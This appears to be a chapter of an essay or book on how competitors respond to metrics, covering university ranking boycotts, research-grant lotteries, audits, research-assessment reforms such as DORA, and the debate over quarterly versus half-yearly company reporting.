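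Some law schools that boycotted the U.S. News rankings have started submitting data again. For the 2026 edition, 157 of the 200 law schools that U.S. News asked for data replied, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). Returning hasn't obviously helped schools' rankings. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) appears to show Wisconsin and Connecticut returning after one year. Over three editions, Wisconsin rose from 40th to 28th and Connecticut from 71st to 50th, but Penn State Dickinson, which stayed out, rose from 89th to 59th.

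Law schools lost little by boycotting the U.S. News survey because U.S. News kept ranking them, but this also meant they were still competing with each other. In April 2026 Stanford took first place alone, and Yale fell to a tie for second with Chicago. Employment and bar exam results now make up 58% of the score. Among 2024 graduates, 98.4% of Stanford's had long-term full-time jobs or were in further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's. About five more Yale graduates in such positions would have closed that gap. A dean who cares about the ranking has as much reason to place those five graduates as before the boycott.

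### Medical schools

Harvard Medical School began a similar boycott in January 2023. The next edition again ranked schools that hadn't sent data, but in 2024 U.S. News stopped numbering medical schools. It sorted them into four tiers, left schools that hadn't replied unranked and dropped its reputation survey. TaxProf Blog's *U.S. News Replaces Ordinal Ranking Of Medical Schools With Tiers* (2024) quotes a *Chronicle of Higher Education* report that one in five of the previous year's top 100 had not returned the questionnaire. The *Chronicle* inferred that U.S. News no longer had the data to keep numbering schools.

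Yet 27% of law schools had refused that year, and U.S. News still assigned every rank near the top. The size of a boycott seems to matter less than whether the ranking body can find the data elsewhere. In the exit game, 20% of universities leaving would be far too few to make the rest leave, but the game omits the ranking body, which may be unable to produce a list without the universities that left.

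Missing data can also badly hurt a participant's rank. In September 2026 several of the best-ranked high schools in western New York fell thousands of places in a U.S. News list after the state did not let U.S. News use their results in Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level work (Wooten (2026), in *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings*). Those schools hadn't chosen to withhold their results, but a college that saw them fall would think hard before withholding its own figures.

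### Utrecht, Zurich and the Sorbonne

Utrecht University stopped sending data to THE in 2023, when it was ranked 66th in the world. It objected, in *Why UU is missing in the THE ranking*, that rankings encourage competition where universities should collaborate, that one number can't describe a whole university, and that the data took a lot of time to supply. THE left it out of the next edition. QS, another large ranking company, kept ranking it without its cooperation, and so did the Shanghai ranking, which doesn't ask universities for data.

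The university newspaper DUB reported that students hoping to work abroad criticized the decision because they wanted a degree that foreign employers would value. It is unclear whether the university has lost any students or money over it. Its librarian Jeroen Bosman hoped other universities would follow, and the University of Zurich did in March 2024. Zurich, which had ranked 80th, complained that rankings reward universities for publishing more papers rather than better ones (The Swiss Times' *University of Zurich drops out of university ranking* (2024)).

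Most of Utrecht's Dutch rivals stayed in the THE ranking after it left. A year later, Cursor's *TU/e drops 17 spots in Times ranking* reported that eleven other Dutch universities were in the top 200. Utrecht still sends no data, and it says universities need to act together. That is sound advice in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma the universities would also need a way to keep one another out of the ranking.

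The Sorbonne announced in 2025 that it would stop sending data to Times Higher Education (THE) from 2026, which would remove it from all THE rankings. Its president, Nathalie Drach-Temam, said the data was neither open nor transparent, and the university had already signed an agreement on research assessment that advises against using rankings. Drach-Temam told Science|Business that THE deserved some credit for letting universities leave, since QS and Shanghai do not. The Sorbonne remains in the Leiden Ranking, which publishes its methods and doesn't combine everything into one score.

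There is no sign yet that many other French universities are following. THE's next edition, published in September 2026, listed 48 French institutions, the same number as the year before (News Tank's *THE 2027* (2026)). THE has announced a cap on self-citations for 2028, which addresses manipulation but not the closed data and single overall score that Utrecht and the Sorbonne had objected to.

### A ranking with an entry fee

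In 2025, Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania made a narrower exit when it decided to stop supplying data for THE's Sustainability Impact Ratings, mainly because THE had begun to charge an annual fee for taking part. It says it was the first Romanian university to do this, and it was absent from the 2026 edition. The German Rectors' Conference had also criticised the fee, but THE kept it.

A fee raises the cost of staying. If it raised the cost in the coordination game from 4 to 6, staying would be worthwhile only while more than 60% of universities stayed, instead of 40%. Many prominent universities were also already absent from the sustainability ratings. According to Babeș-Bolyai University, only one of the top 25 in THE's main world ranking takes part, so an absent university can point out that Oxford and Harvard are absent too. It can't say that about the main ranking, which Babeș-Bolyai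 still considers one of the most important and describes as useful when people treat it as a "proxy".

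## Changing the rules of the contest

Competitors who would lose too much by leaving a contest may still be better off if whoever runs it changes the rules. The table lists the parts of the contest a reformer can change and one way competitors may respond to each change.

| What changes | Example | How competitors may adapt |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | A partial lottery for research grants | Enter more often |
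| The metric | A test whose content is secret | Work out what is likely to be on it |
| The cost of gaming | Audits and penalties | Switch to methods that auditors don't check |
| How many employers use the metric | An agreement to stop counting papers | Keep serving the count for employers outside the agreement |
| How often the metric appears | Company reports every six months | Keep announcing results every quarter |

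### Lotteries for research grants

A smaller prize can make honest work the better choice, as in the two-researcher contest. A funder with a fixed budget can't cut the total prize, but it can make each applicant's effort matter less. One way is a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, analysed how this affects the time researchers spend on proposals. A funder wants the research and uses proposals only to choose what to fund, so most of the work that goes into a proposal is metric-only effort. They cite a survey in which academics at leading American universities spent 19% of their available research time on proposals.

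In their model, an applicant has a project of scientific value v and chooses how strong a proposal, x, to write. Her expected payoff is

(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x).

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, and v₀ is any private benefit of winning, such as a promotion. The research that the researcher gives up while writing is c, and k is the fraction of c she recovers because writing sharpens her ideas. A strong proposal takes less effort to write about a good project than about a poor one, so a proposal's strength is some evidence of the project's quality.

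If reviewers judge proposals perfectly, the winners all write equally strong proposals, just strong enough that nobody with a worse project would gain by matching them. The table shows the results for Gross and Bergstrom's main example, in which good projects are rare and k is one third. The best possible project is worth 100.

| Share of applicants funded | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain to science | Net gain if winning also brings a private benefit of 25 |
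|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 70 | 44 | 26 | 6 |
| 16% | 80 | 62 | 18 | −4 |
| 4% | 90 | 80 | 10 | −14 |

When 16% win, the weakest funded project is worth 70, and its author loses 70 in research by writing the proposal, so she breaks even. The author of the best project loses 49. If a grant also helps her career, each applicant will give up more research to win it, and the programme can leave science worse off than if it didn't exist.

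If the funder instead lets 36% of applicants qualify and draws lots to fund 16%, each qualifier has a four-in-nine chance of a grant. Qualifying is therefore worth four-ninths as much as a certain grant, and applicants give up four-ninths as much research to qualify. The loss per grant is 44, the same as in a contest that funds 36%. Compared with the ordinary contest, the average funded project is worth 10 less, but the research lost to writing proposals falls by 18 per grant. A funder with money for only 4% would get the same net gain of 26 per grant if it also let 36% qualify.

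Real reviewers are less accurate. When few applicants can win, reviewers' errors reduce the effort applicants spend, because polishing an already strong proposal adds little to its chances if reviewers can barely tell the top ones apart. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that funders who play down the role of luck encourage applicants to work too hard on their proposals.

They chose the numbers in their example for illustration and knew of no direct comparison between lotteries and contests. They offer two anecdotes about funders that changed the paperwork but not the prizes. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of an application form, and researchers spent more time on their applications than before. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced short preliminary proposals in 2012, but the total workload barely fell, and the divisions later dropped the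 scheme. Both cases fit the model, in which effort depends on the value and number of grants, though other things may have changed in the same years.

### A lottery in Germany

In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council became the first major funder to use a partial lottery, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. The Swiss National Science Foundation and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation have used lotteries to choose among proposals that reviewers had already approved. Applicants to these schemes still have to write full proposals.

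A German foundation for innovation in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) studies the foundation's Freiraum programme, which had €50 million to award in 2024. Applicants submitted a description of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation received 6,033 descriptions and drew 500 at random, and those applicants could write full proposals. It received 461 proposals and funded 152 after peer review. Applicants who submitted a full proposal had about a one-in-three chance of funding, and most unsuccessful applicants had not spent weeks writing one.

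Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million for ordinary peer review of everyone's full proposal. The larger figure depends on how many applicants would have written a full proposal without a lottery, which the researchers estimated from a survey that about 16% of applicants answered. The saving is probably real, because a full proposal took applicants and their collaborators about 72 hours, but its size is uncertain.

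The short descriptions also took a lot of time. Applicants and collaborators reported spending nearly 11 hours on each, or about 65,000 hours for all the entries, roughly twice the time spent on the full proposals. The funder could ask for less, but an easier entry would attract more people, and research groups might submit several versions of one idea under different names. The number of entries had already risen between the first lottery in 2023 and the second.

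Women's share of the awards rose from 38% in 2022 to about 47% in the lottery years. This increase is weak evidence about lotteries in general, because in 2022 the foundation accepted applications in order of arrival. That rule may favour people who can set aside other commitments to write, so the comparison doesn't show how a lottery would differ from ordinary peer review.

Applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred the lottery. Most liked the reduced workload, but most also thought the conventional method was fairer and more likely to fund good projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. The quality of the roughly 5,000 undrawn ideas is unknown, and an outstanding project had the same small chance of being drawn as a mediocre one. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* warns that lotteries could also badly hurt large research groups by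 leaving a gap in their funding.

### Secret tests and cautious scores

A ranking body that can't change the prize can still change what it measures. Suppose a course has ten topics and the exam covers two. A teacher has 40 hours, and the units pupils learn of each topic equal the square root of the hours she spends on it. If she knows which topics will come up, she spends 20 hours on each, and pupils learn 4.5 units of each and nothing else. If the topics are secret, her best choice is to spend 4 hours on each of the ten, and pupils learn 2 units of each. Total learning rises from 9 to 20, but the exam score falls from 9 to 4, so an official who looked only at scores would think the reform had failed.

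The more a secret test is used, the more people learn about it. Teachers study past papers to guess what will come up, and a developer that can submit many models to a private test learns a little from every score. Replacing the test more often helps, but makes it harder to compare this year's results with last year's. Secrecy also can't protect anything that no test measures, such as the curiosity that opponents of teacher bonuses worried about.

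Another approach is to give the metric less weight than its accuracy seems to justify. In Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming ability, users give a score the weight that makes their predictions most accurate, which is 0.5 when the stakes are 2. If they could commit to a weight of 0.42, competitors would inflate their scores less, and the better of two competitors would have the higher score 78% of the time instead of 75%. But once scores were less inflated, a weight of about 0.59 would give the most accurate predictions. Users would be tempted to break their commitment, and competitors who expected that would go back to inflating their scores.

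Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2025) describes how a ranking body can commit to giving some items less weight to discourage people from distorting them. The body combines these items with others that are related to quality, which get more weight, and publishes only the total score. A lender or employer who sees only the total can't reweight the individual items. The formula can be public, but competitors' separate figures must stay private, which conflicts with the open data that universities such as the Sorbonne want from rankings.

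These models treat any effort to raise a score as deception, but some of it is improvement, as when a pupil raises her mark by learning the subject. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) shows that the best scoring rule depends on whether the aim is to predict results, improve them or find out what causes them. Its method tries a series of rules and observes how people respond. If a school gives homework more weight and pupils do more of it and understand more, the homework was useful, but if only the homework marks rise, the school has learned that pupils can game them. However, pupils or companies that know about the trial might behave differently until it ends, and the method assumes a linear relationship between what people do and their outcomes.

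### Why a new metric starts a new race

None of these scores reduces the value of winning. In a Tullock contest, competitors put in the same amount of effort whatever the judge counts, so a new metric mostly redirects it. This can still be a large improvement if more of the effort benefits other people.

A new metric may also look better than it will prove to be, because nobody has yet had a reason to game it. H-frac held up better than the h-index, but few committees had ever used it to hire anyone, so its record is only weak evidence of how it would perform if they did. Because h-frac splits citations among co-authors, a senior researcher judged by it could raise her score by leaving a junior colleague off a paper, and some useful collaborations might not happen.

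### Audits and false accusations

A ranking body can also keep the metric and make gaming riskier. Heavy enough penalties stopped cheating in the contamination game between AI developers and in the model of Chile's inspection stations.

In both models, honest competitors never pay the penalty. Suppose faking a figure is worth $1,000, the fine is $10,000, and audits catch 12% of fakers. Faking then costs $1,200 on average, so nobody does it. But if audits also wrongly punish 4% of honest competitors, honesty costs $400 on average. Faking now adds only $800 to a competitor's expected fines, so it becomes worthwhile. A fine of $15,000 would restore the deterrent, but it would also be a bigger injustice to everyone wrongly punished.

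A second check can prevent most false accusations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 researchers fake their data, and a screening program flags 90% of them and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 45 fakers and about 48 honest researchers. If investigators then examine the original data of those 93 people and are equally accurate, they will confirm about 41 fakers and wrongly accuse two or three honest researchers. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second program that also judged papers by their wording would probably flag many of the same innocent authors.

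Investigators can rarely examine everyone, so they have to decide where to look. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes a way to find the organisations most willing to game a payment rule, such as health insurers that receive more money when they report more illness. An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be exaggerating or may have sicker customers. The method represents each organisation's aversion to gaming as a number, λ, that multiplies its cost of gaming, and looks for the organisations with the lowest λ. It assumes that they all face the same payment rule and that reporting the same false diagnosis takes each of them similar effort.

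An auditor who concentrates on the most suspicious cases also gives cheats a reason to look ordinary. The citation rings that spread their citations over many journals had already learned to do this. Checking some competitors at random takes more work per cheat caught, but no cheat can be sure of avoiding a check.

### DORA, CoARA and China

Universities can agree to stop using a metric even if none would gain by stopping alone. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) began at a meeting of cell biologists in 2012. It asks employers and funders not to use journal impact factors to judge individual researchers. More than 20,000 people and organisations have signed it. Organisations that sign commit to its principles, but DORA doesn't inspect their hiring decisions.

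The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of an agreement published in 2022, and more than 700 organisations, most of them European, have joined. Members promise to base assessment mainly on expert judgement, to abandon inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index, and to avoid using university rankings when they assess researchers. They also promise to draw up an action plan and show progress within about five years, though a member that falls behind faces embarrassment more than punishment.

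When only some employers join a reform, much of the old incentive remains. Suppose a young researcher can spend a year on one careful paper or two hurried ones. The careful paper raises her chances by 10 percentage points with employers who read applicants' work, and the hurried ones raise them by 10 points with employers who count papers. Hurrying is the better choice if more than half of the jobs she might apply for are with employers who count papers. When Utrecht University announced in 2021 that it would drop the impact factor from hiring and promotion, more than 150 Dutch academics signed an open letter against the national reforms behind the move. They feared that assessment would become more arbitrary and that Dutch researchers would lose standing abroad.

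China's government could change the rules for all its universities at once. Many had paid cash for papers in international journals, in some cases tens of thousands of dollars for one in *Nature* or *Science*. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told institutions to end these payments and to stop basing hiring and promotion directly on counts of internationally indexed papers. Committees were to judge a few representative works instead, including some from Chinese journals. The ministries fund and evaluate universities, so they have enforcement power that DORA and CoARA lack.

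The rules removed a reward for quantity without creating more jobs. A researcher who can submit only five papers has less reason to split her studies into several papers but more reason to get all five into famous journals, especially if the committee has no time to read them. A hospital choosing between doctors may also keep counting papers informally.

The effects of these reforms are hard to measure. DORA and CoARA don't require members to publish comparable figures on whom they hire and why, and professors still know which journals are prestigious after their university removes the impact factor from its forms. China's output of internationally indexed papers has continued to grow since 2020, but it might have grown faster without the rules. A better test would compare the records of people hired before and after a reform, at institutions that adopted it and at similar ones that didn't.

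### Quarterly and half-yearly reports

Governments have changed how often companies must publish financial reports, so firms under different rules can be compared. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, though some stock exchanges had required quarterly reports earlier. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compares firms that had to start reporting more often with firms whose schedule stayed the same. Among the firms that had to report more often, investment in fixed assets, such as factories and machines, fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the other firms, and it stayed lower for at least five years.

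Productivity and sales growth fell when firms reported more often. Productivity should have risen if the reports had simply stopped managers from wasting money. The drop in investment also came mainly from industries where new equipment takes longer to pay off. Both results point to pressure for quick profits, as in Stein's model, where managers raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's.

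The finding fits less well with Stein's view that managers cut what investors can't see, since a factory is hard to hide. Kraft and colleagues reply that investors may see the factory but can't tell whether poor early results mean a bad project or a slow one. With reports every three months, a good project has more chances to look bad before it succeeds.

Britain required firms to publish interim statements between their half-yearly reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found that both changes had virtually no effect on investment. The British rule was much milder than the American one, because a firm could describe its position in words without giving any profit figure. Among firms that had already reported quarterly by choice, the share giving both sales and earnings fell from 52% in 2005 to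 19% in 2010. The British result doesn't contradict the American study, because the American firms had to publish a number that investors could compare with a forecast, and most of the British firms did not publish one.

By October 2016 only 45 British firms, or 9% of the sample, had used their freedom to stop reporting. Those firms were more likely to lose coverage by the analysts who write about firms for investors. A company that stops reporting while its rivals continue may look as if it has something to hide, much like a university missing from a ranking. Permission to leave a contest may therefore change little if leaving alone puts a competitor at a disadvantage.

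That matters for the American proposal, which would also make half-yearly reporting optional. In 2025 President Trump and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, both spoke in favour of a change (Troutman Pepper Locke, *SEC Considers Shift to Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, 2025). The SEC published a formal proposal on 5 May 2026 (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Companies could choose to file a new half-yearly form instead of the quarterly one.

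The proposal drew a large public response, most of it opposed. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reports more than 63,000 individual letters and 66,000 further signatures on form letters by the July deadline. *Investors are flooding the SEC with complaints* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of more than 200,000 comments. The SEC was still posting letters at the time, which may explain part of the difference. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, one public tracker had found 107,800 submissions against the proposal and 255 in favour by 18 July. Organised campaigns produced many of these, so the totals are better evidence of how strongly some investors feel than of what the rule would do.

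Some of the academic comments were more favourable. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), written by researchers who study company disclosure, supports letting firms choose whether to report quarterly. It cites research on filings from 1996 to 2006, which found that about 80% of quarterly forms came out after the company had announced its earnings and that share prices hardly reacted to the form itself. The letter argues that investors would lose little news because many companies would keep announcing quarterly earnings voluntarily.

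The same argument weakens the case that the rule would free managers from short-term pressure. Managers cut research to meet analysts' forecasts of quarterly earnings. If companies keep announcing those earnings, the target remains even without the official form. Investors would then have a less standardised account of how each company reached its figure. The letter itself warns that managers choose what to include in voluntary announcements.

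The SEC's rule on half-yearly reporting was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms. If the SEC adopts the rule, companies could begin reporting half-yearly as soon as 2027.

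### The case for keeping metrics

A committee that throws out its metric still has to choose someone, and its members' judgement can be worse than a gamed number. Suppose a metric picks the better of two applicants 75% of the time. The committee is right 80% of the time when it knows neither applicant. In a quarter of cases, one applicant is a member's former student, and the committee always picks that person and is right half the time. Overall it is right 72.5% of the time, slightly less often than the metric. Its mistakes also repeatedly harm people without connections, who have no score to cite when they complain.

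People compete for good opinions as well as for points. The research assistants in Wang's model worked ever harder for strong recommendation letters, which are personal judgements. Without a paper count, an applicant might spend less time splitting studies into several papers and more time flattering the people who will assess her. That effort can be just as wasteful, and it is harder for outsiders to see.

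The best-known evidence of favouritism in research funding comes from Sweden. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (1997), obtained the scores that reviewers at the Swedish Medical Research Council had given fellowship applicants. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to receive the same competence score, and applicants with ties to a reviewer scored higher than equally productive applicants without them. When Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the study a decade later, women were no longer at a disadvantage, but reviewers' colleagues still received higher scores.

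Metrics can be unfair too. A count of papers penalises anyone who took time off to care for a child, and a citation count favours people in crowded fields. But a university can find such a bias in a published formula and correct it for everyone, while a reviewer may not know she is biased. Wennerås and Wold could show that the Swedish reviewers were biased only because they had independent measures of the applicants' work, including the total impact factor of the journals in which each applicant had published.
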